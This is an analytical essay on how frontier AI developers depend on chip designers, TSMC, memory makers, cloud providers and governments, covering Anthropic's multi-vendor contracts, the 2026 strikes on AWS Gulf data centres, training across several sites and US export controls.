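Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) is more favourable to Nvidia's rivals. It forecasts that shipments of custom chips, which large buyers design for their own use, will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs like Nvidia's. On those figures, Nvidia would sell more chips but lose share. Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* describes custom chips taking over predictable, high-volume work while GPUs keep the tasks that need flexibility.

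### What a second kind of chip requires

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Any group of accelerators with enough memory can hold the weights, but the software that calculates quickly with them is much harder to move from one type of accelerator to another.

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, without specifying most details of the chip. A compiler then translates the code into instructions for a particular chip. For the operations that take the most time, engineers also write kernels, short programs that control when the chip fetches numbers from memory and how it divides the work among its calculating units. On Nvidia's chips, they write kernels with CUDA, a programming platform released in 2007. Researchers have been learning CUDA ever since, and they often publish new techniques first as CUDA code. CUDA kernels don't run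 on TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which arrange memory and calculating units differently, so engineers have to write new ones. Moving to AMD is easier because AMD designed its platform to resemble CUDA.

Large models need many chips at once, so engineers also have to divide each model to suit the network. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 GPUs through switches, and any GPU can reach any other at the same speed. TPUs connect directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, which can hold 9,216 Ironwood chips. On the grid, engineers try to put the parts of a model that exchange the most data next to each other. A model divided to suit one network may run slowly on the other.

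Engineers then have to check the arithmetic. Computers round their results, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A common number format for AI keeps only two to three digits. Chips from different designers add in different orders, so the same model gives slightly different results on each. Most of these differences are harmless, but engineers have to tell them from mistakes.

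Specialists have to do this work, and they have to repeat some of it for every new model or generation of chips. The cost hardly depends on how many chips the developer uses. Suppose supporting a second kind of chip takes 200 engineers at $1 million a year each. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute would recover that $200 million if the new chips cut its bill by 2%, but one that spends $500 million would need a 40% cut. Smaller developers will therefore probably stay with Nvidia unless a cloud company does the porting for them.

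### Anthropic's three kinds of chip

Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and it has since signed large contracts for all three. Forkast also lists AMD's Instinct GPUs. Such announcements often mix working chips with chips not yet made, so the table separates them.

| Chips | In use or on the way | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | First gigawatt under way in 2026 | 3.5 to 5 gigawatts, mostly from 2027 |
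| Amazon Trainium | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips by October 2025 | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Nvidia | Over 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis | Up to 1 gigawatt through Microsoft; 133 megawatts in Norway |

CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* give the TPU figures, but they differ on the size of the later deliveries. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the Memphis contract, and Forkast describes the Norwegian one. For scale, Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

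The contracts spread Anthropic's purchases across suppliers but also commit it to them. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to its stock market listing filing, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. None of the three will get more than 44% of the total, but a customer that has to pay anyway can't convincingly threaten to leave before the contract ends. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to Dina (2026) in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, and Anthropic has warned investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. Lending gives a supplier a second way to put pressure on its customer.

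Anthropic has been unusually open about how using a variety of chips complicates its operations. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude gave some users worse answers in August and September of that year. One fault, which had little to do with the kind of chip, was a routing error that sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model.

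The other two faults arose on TPUs. A wrong setting on some TPU servers occasionally made Claude choose a very unlikely token (a word or part of a word), so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. This fault didn't affect customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services.

The last fault was in the compiler. To choose each token, a program ranks the candidates by probability and keeps the most likely ones. On TPUs, the compiler had changed some steps from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers because the chip handles those faster. Calculations at different precisions could then rank different candidates first, so the program sometimes dropped the most likely one. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a different compiler bug. A fast, approximate method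 for finding the most likely candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain settings and when handling certain numbers of requests at once. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

Running Claude on several platforms made these faults harder to diagnose, because the symptoms differed across platforms and complaints did not suggest a single cause. But a developer that used only TPUs could still have had both TPU faults, and they might have affected its whole service. It would probably have found them sooner, with only one kind of chip to investigate.

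In return, Anthropic is better able to survive the loss of a chip supplier. If it lost TPUs, its other chips would presumably be busy already, so it couldn't move all of its work to them. But Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. Even after losing 45% of its capacity, it could probably keep serving them by postponing research, much as Germany took nitrogen from farming to make explosives. It could do this quickly only because Claude already runs on the other chips.

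### Google and OpenAI

Google has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and TPUs provided almost 4 million of them.

Google looks less independent of Nvidia when measured by spending. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or roughly $18 billion, while it spent only $12–13 billion on TPUs. The comparison overstates Google's dependence somewhat, because the Nvidia figure includes networking equipment. Many of Google's cloud customers also want Nvidia chips. But even Google, which has the best alternative to Nvidia, has had to buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips because it couldn't get enough TPUs, according to one industry analyst.

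OpenAI, by contrast, relied predominantly on Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at that time at 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of its own chips, which it is designing with Broadcom. These plans total 26 gigawatts, nearly fourteen times its capacity at the end of the year. The Nvidia plan was a letter of intent, and the first AMD and Broadcom chips were not due until the second half of 2026.

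CRN reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, and OpenAI is preparing a second version. But a first chip has to perform well in use before it can replace much of an Nvidia fleet, and OpenAI probably still does most of its work on Nvidia chips.

The terms of the AMD agreement suggest how strongly software ties buyers to Nvidia. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each as OpenAI installs more AMD chips and AMD's share price rises. AMD was evidently willing to pay a great deal for a customer large enough to make its software worth improving.

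### The same foundry

Except for Huawei, the main designers depend on TSMC. Epoch AI lists the processes that make their recent chips.

| Accelerator | Design partner | TSMC process |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | – | 4 nm |
| Google TPU v6 | Broadcom | 5 nm |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Broadcom | 3 nm |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Marvell, Alchip | 5 nm |
| AMD MI350 | – | 3 nm |

TSMC's 4-nanometre process is a refinement of its 5-nanometre one, so Blackwell, TPU v6 and Trainium2 have competed for largely the same production lines. They also need the same kind of advanced packaging. TSMC makes custom chips for all five hyperscalers, according to Tom's Hardware. A developer that uses accelerators from three designers may therefore still depend on a single manufacturer.

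Broadcom is a less obvious shared dependency. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are all increasing. A serious problem at Broadcom could delay several alternatives to Nvidia at once.

Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain, which Huawei turned to after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. They made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025, but few developers outside China use them.

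The American company Groq also avoided TSMC. Another foundry made Groq's first chip with an old process. The chip kept its data in fast memory on the processor itself, so it needed no high-bandwidth memory. But each chip held only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, would need more than 300 chips just to store the weights. Groq was the most independent alternative to Nvidia, but in December 2025 Nvidia licensed its technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired its founder. Nvidia is now using that technology to broaden its own range.

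### The memory shortage

All the accelerators in the table use high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The research firm Counterpoint put SK Hynix at 57% of revenue from this memory in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung at 22% and Micron at 21%, and expected Samsung to pass 30% in 2026. With three suppliers, this stage is more dispersed than leading-edge fabrication. But SK Hynix and Samsung produce mostly in South Korea, so a halt to exports from there could remove more than three quarters of the supply.

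Memory makers follow a common standard, so a chip designer can switch memory suppliers more easily than a developer can switch accelerators. The designer still has to test each memory product with its own chip, and Samsung spent well over a year getting one version through Nvidia's tests. The newest generation, HBM4, needs a more complex base die. SK Hynix has TSMC make that die, so trouble at TSMC could now reduce the supply of memory as well as processors.

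Memory is short because high-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory, new plants take years to build, and each accelerator needs more high-bandwidth memory than before. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, while its B300, released three years later, has 288. In December 2025 an executive vice-president of Micron called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" he had seen in 25 years in the industry. It has spread to consumers because the same companies make memory for phones and computers. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the research firm IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise by about 29% this year.

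Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. Under these conditions, new accelerator designs add little to total supply. If there is enough memory for ten million accelerators of a given size, a new designer can get memory only if the others get less. A new design gives buyers another choice of supplier, but it gives them more compute only if it does more computation per gigabyte of memory.

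Anthropic has warned investors that its computing capacity relies on a few makers of chips and memory, mainly East Asian, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026). The company uses three kinds of accelerator, but this doesn't remove the risk.

### How much leverage Nvidia has lost

Competing designs have probably reduced Nvidia's pricing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had used any TPUs. The terms are private, and the saving may include the value of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the claim is plausible, because Nvidia can afford large discounts. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If Nvidia took 30% off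 a price of $35,000, it would still receive nearly four times the production cost.

Here, a second source helps the buyer even though it goes unused. This works best for developers large enough to port their models, since Nvidia knows that a small company can't easily leave. A threat to switch is also more convincing from a developer with working TPU software than from one that has only looked into it.

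Nvidia keeps more of its power over allocation, meaning who gets chips first when there aren't enough. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that buyers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to its rivals. Ross was selling a competing chip at the time, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company allocates chips fairly. But buyers would have reason to worry even if Nvidia never punished anyone, because a company that loses its place in the queue may find no spare chips at Google or AMD.

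Some of the leverage Nvidia loses may pass to its suppliers. When more designers bid for the same memory, the memory makers can charge all of them more. SK Hynix's operating profit was 58% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2025, a high figure for an industry that has often sold memory at a loss. TSMC also gains, because it can sell Google or Amazon any capacity that Nvidia doesn't want.

Competing chip designs offer almost no protection against the loss of TSMC itself. Developers could still run their models on the chips they have, but their computing power would grow far less than planned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. A developer that planned to quadruple its compute over the next year but received no new chips would end the year with a quarter of what it expected, whichever accelerators it had ordered.

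Developers also have less reason to prepare for a halt in production at TSMC than for Nvidia refusing to supply them. A developer that Nvidia cut off would fall behind its competitors, so each has a strong reason to support a second kind of chip. A halt at TSMC would stop all of them from growing at the same time. A developer that had paid for a version of its chip to be made at Samsung or Intel would then gain a large advantage, but until the halt it would bear a cost that its rivals avoided.

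## Data centres and cloud providers

Developers also need somewhere to run their accelerators, and most frontier developers run at least some of them in another company's data centre. As with foundries, a second site helps a developer withstand fires and attacks. If that site has a different owner, it also helps when the first owner raises prices or refuses service.

Spreading computing across locations does not have the same effect as spreading it across owners. In October 2025 a software fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services for about fifteen hours, including some for customers who mainly used its sites elsewhere. Data centres with different owners can also share a weakness. In July 2024 a fault on one power line in the same area made about 60 data centres switch to backup power at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which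 sets reliability standards for the grid.

### Who owns compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures are approximate because the data omit some owners, but ownership seems to be growing more concentrated while Nvidia's share of chip design slips.

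In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of what five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
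| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because it is unclear how each divides its chips between its frontier lab and other work, such as cloud rental or choosing which posts to show people.

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's operating AI compute at that time at roughly 16 million, so more than 60% of it was used for other purposes. In an emergency a developer might be able to rent some of that, but it would have to outbid current users, and rental prices had already risen by about 30% by May 2026. This reserve may also shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their combined share will double in about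 two and a half years.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and some of the companies they rent from sell competing models. Google rents hardware to both while selling its own Gemini models. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models through SpaceXAI, rents to Anthropic and Google. Unlike an ordinary supplier, such a provider has a motive to refuse capacity to a rival, because it may win the rival's customers if the rival's service fails. It may also learn of a rival's plans early, since the rival has to order capacity before it can expand.

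### What the contracts allow

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone provides about a quarter of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

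Nobody can build a data centre of that size in 90 days, so Anthropic would have to find finished capacity elsewhere. IDC (2026) notes that Anthropic chose SpaceX over smaller AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, to get a larger block of capacity, which suggests that few providers could replace SpaceX. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year. While compute is scarce, it could probably rent the chips to another customer or use them for Grok, although Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual price. If compute became plentiful, the same clause would favour Anthropic, which could leave or demand a discount.

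A long contract without an early-termination clause gives a tenant more security and less freedom. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft make it hard for Anthropic to threaten to leave, but they also give those companies a reason to build capacity for it. Colossus 1 already existed, which may be why SpaceX could accept a tenant that was free to leave after three months.

The timing of payment also affects what a provider loses by cutting off a customer. A provider that bills monthly loses income as soon as it stops the service, whereas one that has taken a year's payment in advance keeps the money unless it agrees to refund it or a court orders it to. Some providers also depend heavily on one customer. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so CoreWeave could hardly have afforded to cut Microsoft off.

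Exclusive contracts are the most direct obstacle to a second source of compute. Until January 2025 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. It then accepted a right of first refusal instead, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right as well, and in return OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI has since added other providers, including Amazon in February 2026.

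Many cloud providers also own part of the AI developers that rent their computing capacity. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth some $135 billion. If Microsoft refused to serve OpenAI and this cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose about $13.5 billion on its shares, in addition to the cloud revenue. Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, and Forkast reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside an order for 2 gigawatts of AMD chips.

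Such stakes make a cloud provider less likely to refuse service suddenly, but they can give it other influence over the developer. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that the agreements Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the cloud companies some rights of consultation and control. The agreements also required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. A provider with these rights may never need to threaten a developer, because it can object to a plan before the developer carries it out.

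### When a provider refuses

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a military intelligence unit in the Israeli defence ministry, without any government ordering it to. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its business records, found evidence for parts of the report, and acted under terms that forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

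The refusal may have done little to stop the work. According to The Guardian, the unit moved its data out within days of the first report, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The unit benefited from the delay and from the prospect of another provider hosting the data.

Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and gave it about a day's notice. Parler could in principle have moved to many other providers, but it was largely offline for a month because others also turned it away. Whatever makes one company refuse a customer, such as public anger, may make its competitors refuse too, so using providers with different owners protects mainly against a dispute with one of them.

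Neither customer was a frontier developer. A cloud company that cut off OpenAI or Anthropic would lose billions of dollars a year, and every other large tenant would start looking for a backup. A provider is more likely to use milder pressure, such as delaying a tenant's access to new chips.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The best evidence on dispersing sites comes from the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with power and network connections separate from the other zones'. The zones of a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that data can pass between them almost instantly (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). A customer that runs its service in two or three zones should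 hardly notice when one fails.

Iranian drones struck a data centre in one of AWS's three zones in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March. AWS at first attributed the resulting fire to "objects that struck the data center", and firefighters shut off the power. Customers with copies in the other zones carried on. Others tried to move to those zones, and the extra demand forced some to wait or accept a different type of machine. Two developers who name the same backup would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

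About 17 hours after the first zone failed, a second one lost power. AWS then could not start new machines anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone kept working. Its main storage service, which had worked normally after the first failure, began to fail on a large share of requests. AWS also lost a zone in its Bahrain region when a drone landed near a data centre there.

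AWS designed the storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone. Losing a second is much worse for two general reasons, the first of which is capacity. Suppose a company needs 100 servers and puts 50 in each of three zones. If it loses one zone, it still has the 100 it needs, but if it loses two, it has only 50.

The other reason is to keep copies of the data consistent. Many databases keep one copy in each of three zones and accept a change once two copies have recorded it. If one zone fails, the two remaining copies can still be checked against each other. If two fail, there is no way to check whether the last copy is missing a recent change, so the database stops accepting new ones to avoid conflicting records, which could lead a bank, for example, to make the same payment twice.

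Three zones give excellent protection against fires and broken transformers, which rarely strike two sites on the same day. In war, the zones' failures had a common cause. A hundred kilometres of separation gives little protection against drones that can fly across the Gulf, and moving the zones much further apart would slow the exchange of data between them.

### Who could leave

Customers with a recent backup in another region recovered fastest. *EnterpriseAM*, a business news site that used the UAE region, moved to another AWS region and restored missing data by hand from its own office systems. It reported that the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payments firm Alaan and several others were also running again within days.

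How long customers had to leave made a large difference. Customers in the UAE had those 17 hours between the first loss and the second, although Christian (2026) calls the losses simultaneous in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers in Bahrain had about a month. Iran struck an AWS site there again on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), and the region became unavailable after losing a second zone that month. By then, according to AWS status reports reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, most customers had followed the company's advice to leave.

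Some customers could not legally move their workloads abroad, because data-residency rules require certain organisations, such as government agencies, banks and hospitals, to keep their data within the country. Christian says these customers had to endure the outage, and names three large Emirati banks among the companies that reported serious disruption. It is unclear how many customers the rules kept from moving, since an organisation without a foreign backup could not have moved anyway.

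These customers could have kept a copy with Microsoft or Oracle, which also have data centres in the UAE. That copy would have satisfied the residency rules and survived the strikes on Amazon, but it would still have been within range of the same drones. A government that wants both local storage and protection from attack may have to allow encrypted backups abroad, at least in wartime.

Amazon's size helped the customers who left the Gulf, because AWS could offer them sites in Europe, Asia and the United States that ran the same software. A cloud company whose only site was in the Gulf could not have done this. One large owner can therefore disperse sites better than several small ones, but this increases dependence on that owner.

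### Recovery after six months

On the first day AWS expected to restore power within hours. The next day it estimated at least a day, and by 30 April several months. In September AWS gave up on one of the UAE zones, saying it could not recover data that customers had kept only there. It was still working on the other two, including the one that had kept running in March, and gave no date for reopening.

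The outcome in Bahrain was worse. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage exceeded what services spread over several zones "are designed to withstand". Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that AWS had "exhausted every option" for recovering what customers had left behind and promised no further news on the region until early 2027. In July, when the region was already out of use, Iran claimed to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles, but BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* found no confirmation from Amazon or either government.

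Data centres are probably harder to repair than Germany's bombed factories were. Water from firefighting added to the damage in the Gulf, and water harms electronics much more than heavy machinery. AWS was also trying to make repairs during a war, when a rebuilt site might be hit again.

Iran's strikes on AWS did little direct harm to frontier AI because the facilities hit were mainly ordinary cloud data centres. The strikes did disrupt Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use AI models. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but has not disclosed any effect on its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

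Plans for larger AI sites in the region have suffered more. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI was to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE but had not signed a lease by September. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 920,000 H100-equivalents for each gigawatt it used. At that ratio, its one-gigawatt share would have held more than half as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the time, all within range of Iranian missiles. The UAE is now considering underground data centres, though their power and cooling connections would still be exposed.

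### Why training is hard to spread

A cloud customer can copy a website to another continent in an afternoon. Training a frontier model is harder to move or divide because its accelerators must keep exchanging results.

Distance rules out some of these exchanges. Large models consist of layers, and engineers often split a layer among several chips, which must combine their results before the next layer can start. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs four such exchanges for each. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so 400 exchanges between two sites that far apart would add about 2 seconds to the processing of each small group of examples. Inside one building the delay is a few thousandths of that. Each site therefore needs enough chips to hold at least one complete working copy of the model.

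The copies can be further apart. Each site works through its own share of the training examples and calculates a correction for every weight in the model. The sites then exchange and average these corrections, so that all the copies stay the same, and begin the next step. The time this takes depends on the size of the model and the speed of the link:

exchange time = number of weights × bits per correction ÷ link speed

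For a model with a trillion weights and 16 bits per correction, each site must send 16 trillion bits. The table assumes two sites, 20 seconds of calculation per step, and chips that sit idle during the exchange.

| Link speed | Exchange time | Time lost if sites exchange every step | Time lost if they exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 89% | 7% |
| 1 terabit a second | 16 seconds | 44% | 0.8% |
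| 10 terabits a second | 1.6 seconds | 7% | 0.1% |

Good software hides some of the delay by sending the first corrections while the chips are still computing the rest. A company spending tens of billions of dollars on the data centres at either end can also afford to lay more fibre.

The last column shows a cheaper approach, in which each site takes many steps by itself before the sites compare results, so a slow link is enough. However, the copies of the model drift apart in the meantime, and averaging them may give a worse model than constant exchange would. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that their method, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training while eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less often, but they tested it only on models with at most 400 million weights.

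Limits on power supply push developers to use several sites, even if they would prefer not to. OpenAI expects to use "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, and few places on any grid could deliver ten. So developers build where they can get electricity and then try to connect the sites.

In Huston's principle, this is the kind of dispersion that relieves congestion. Every site is busy, so none is in reserve. If training needs all the sites at once, adding more can make it less reliable. Extra sites make training more robust only if the software can continue without one of them.

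### How far training across sites had come by 2026

Google has trained frontier models across several data centres at once since its first Gemini model in 2023. It trained Gemini 2.5 this way, on groups of 8,960 TPUs. When some chips failed during that run, the software dropped a small part of the group and continued at about 97% of full speed while engineers dealt with the fault. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time calculating. Google owns the network between the data centres and did not say how far apart they were.

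Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, and reported 96% of the speed it would have expected without the separation. The test measured only speed, and a frontier run uses many times more chips. In November 2025 Microsoft used its own fibre to connect new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, which are a similar distance apart, so that they could train one model together. It didn't publish comparable measurements.

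Smaller groups have used slower connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 14 servers across three continents. The chips were calculating 83% of the time, compared with 96% when all the servers were in the United States. In 2026 Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Another 2026 project, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet, using computers belonging to many participants.

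By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token. This gives about 5 × 10²³ calculations for Covenant-72B. Estimates for the largest frontier runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶, a thousand times more. Training over the internet therefore works, but at a scale that frontier developers passed years ago. A developer with its own fibre can already spread a frontier run over several sites and lose only a few per cent of training speed.

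These results do much more to reduce dependence on a single site than on a single owner. Google and Microsoft control the chips, fibre and software at all their sites. A developer that wanted to train one model across rented Amazon and Google data centres would need a very fast link between the two competitors, and would have to synchronise Google's TPUs with Amazon's Trainium chips. If one provider withdrew, the developer could continue more slowly with the other, as long as it had saved recent copies of the model there.

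Much of a developer's research doesn't need this kind of connection. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. Developers can run separate experiments at different sites without linking them, and researchers can then compare the results.

### Running finished models

Answering users' requests is the easiest work to spread across data centres, because each copy of a trained model runs independently. This work took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of fast memory. Operators often use more chips per copy to serve more people at once, but a copy still fits easily in one building.

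A data centre's distance hardly matters to most users. A round trip to one 10,000 kilometres away takes about a tenth of a second, while the model takes many seconds to write a long answer. If a region fails, the operator can send its users' requests to another that has a copy of the model and enough free chips.

The number of free chips needed falls as the number of sites rises. If n equal sites share the work, they can absorb the loss of any one only if they are normally no busier than:

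maximum normal load = (n − 1) ÷ n

If two sites are to keep serving every request after one fails, each has to keep half of its capacity free. With five sites the share falls to a fifth, and with ten to a tenth. Developers can run experiments on the spare chips until a site fails. If five sites each run at 90% of capacity and one fails, the other four can handle only 89% of the requests, and about one user in nine gets no answer.

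Hosting a finished model with several data centre owners is also fairly common already. Businesses can get OpenAI's models through Microsoft and Amazon or from OpenAI itself, and Anthropic's through several cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that including the chips these cloud companies use to sell the models would add roughly a quarter to each developer's compute. A business with accounts at two of these companies can switch when one has trouble, without changing models. The business still depends on the developer, which decides who may sell the model.

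## Governments that can reach every supplier at once

A business that can get Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft has little to fear from a dispute with one of them. But all three are American companies, and an order from the US government could stop all of them on the same day, so having three suppliers gives the business no more protection against that government than having one.

### Counting suppliers by government

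A state can reach a source if it can make that source stop selling, either through its law or by controlling something the supplier needs. For any one state:

supply left after a state's refusal = total capacity − capacity of every source the state can reach

Of the five main designers of accelerators, only Huawei is not American. Suppose a buyer divided its purchases among the five in proportion to their shipments in late 2025. It would keep about a third of its supply if Nvidia refused to sell to it, but only 3% if the US government stopped all four American companies from doing so. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is about 4,800 when each company counts separately, and about 9,400 when companies from the same country count as one.

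The result of the calculation differs for each government, and their reach overlaps. Suppose a German company designs a processor with American software, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan on Dutch machines. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could each stop production. Moving the work to TSMC's plant in Arizona would protect the company against a blockade of Taiwan but give the American government more direct control over the chips.

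### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. Its foreign direct product rule extends this power to goods that have never been in the United States. Under the rule, an AI chip needs an American licence if it meets three tests. The first is whether a foreign factory made it with certain American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. The second is whether it is powerful enough to be on the control list. The third concerns where it is going and who will receive it.

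Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, using American design software. Switching to Samsung wouldn't help the customer, because every leading-edge foundry outside China, including Samsung, uses American software and machines.

American police can't shut a factory in Taiwan, so the rule works mainly because foreign manufacturers need American machines, spare parts and customers. In May 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips that Huawei designed. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that month and stopped deliveries in September. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but the refusal cost TSMC little because other customers took the capacity, and its revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020.

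The rule can be evaded. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million AI processors from TSMC through other companies.

The United States can also come under such pressure. In May 2025 it required licences for chip-design software going to China, and in July it withdrew the requirement as part of a deal to restore Chinese exports of rare earths. Each country controlled a stage of the supply chain that the other could not quickly replace.

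### Chip licences

A licence gives a government finer control than a ban, because officials can attach conditions and change them later. In April 2025, the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls on China. In July it agreed to allow the sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from them.

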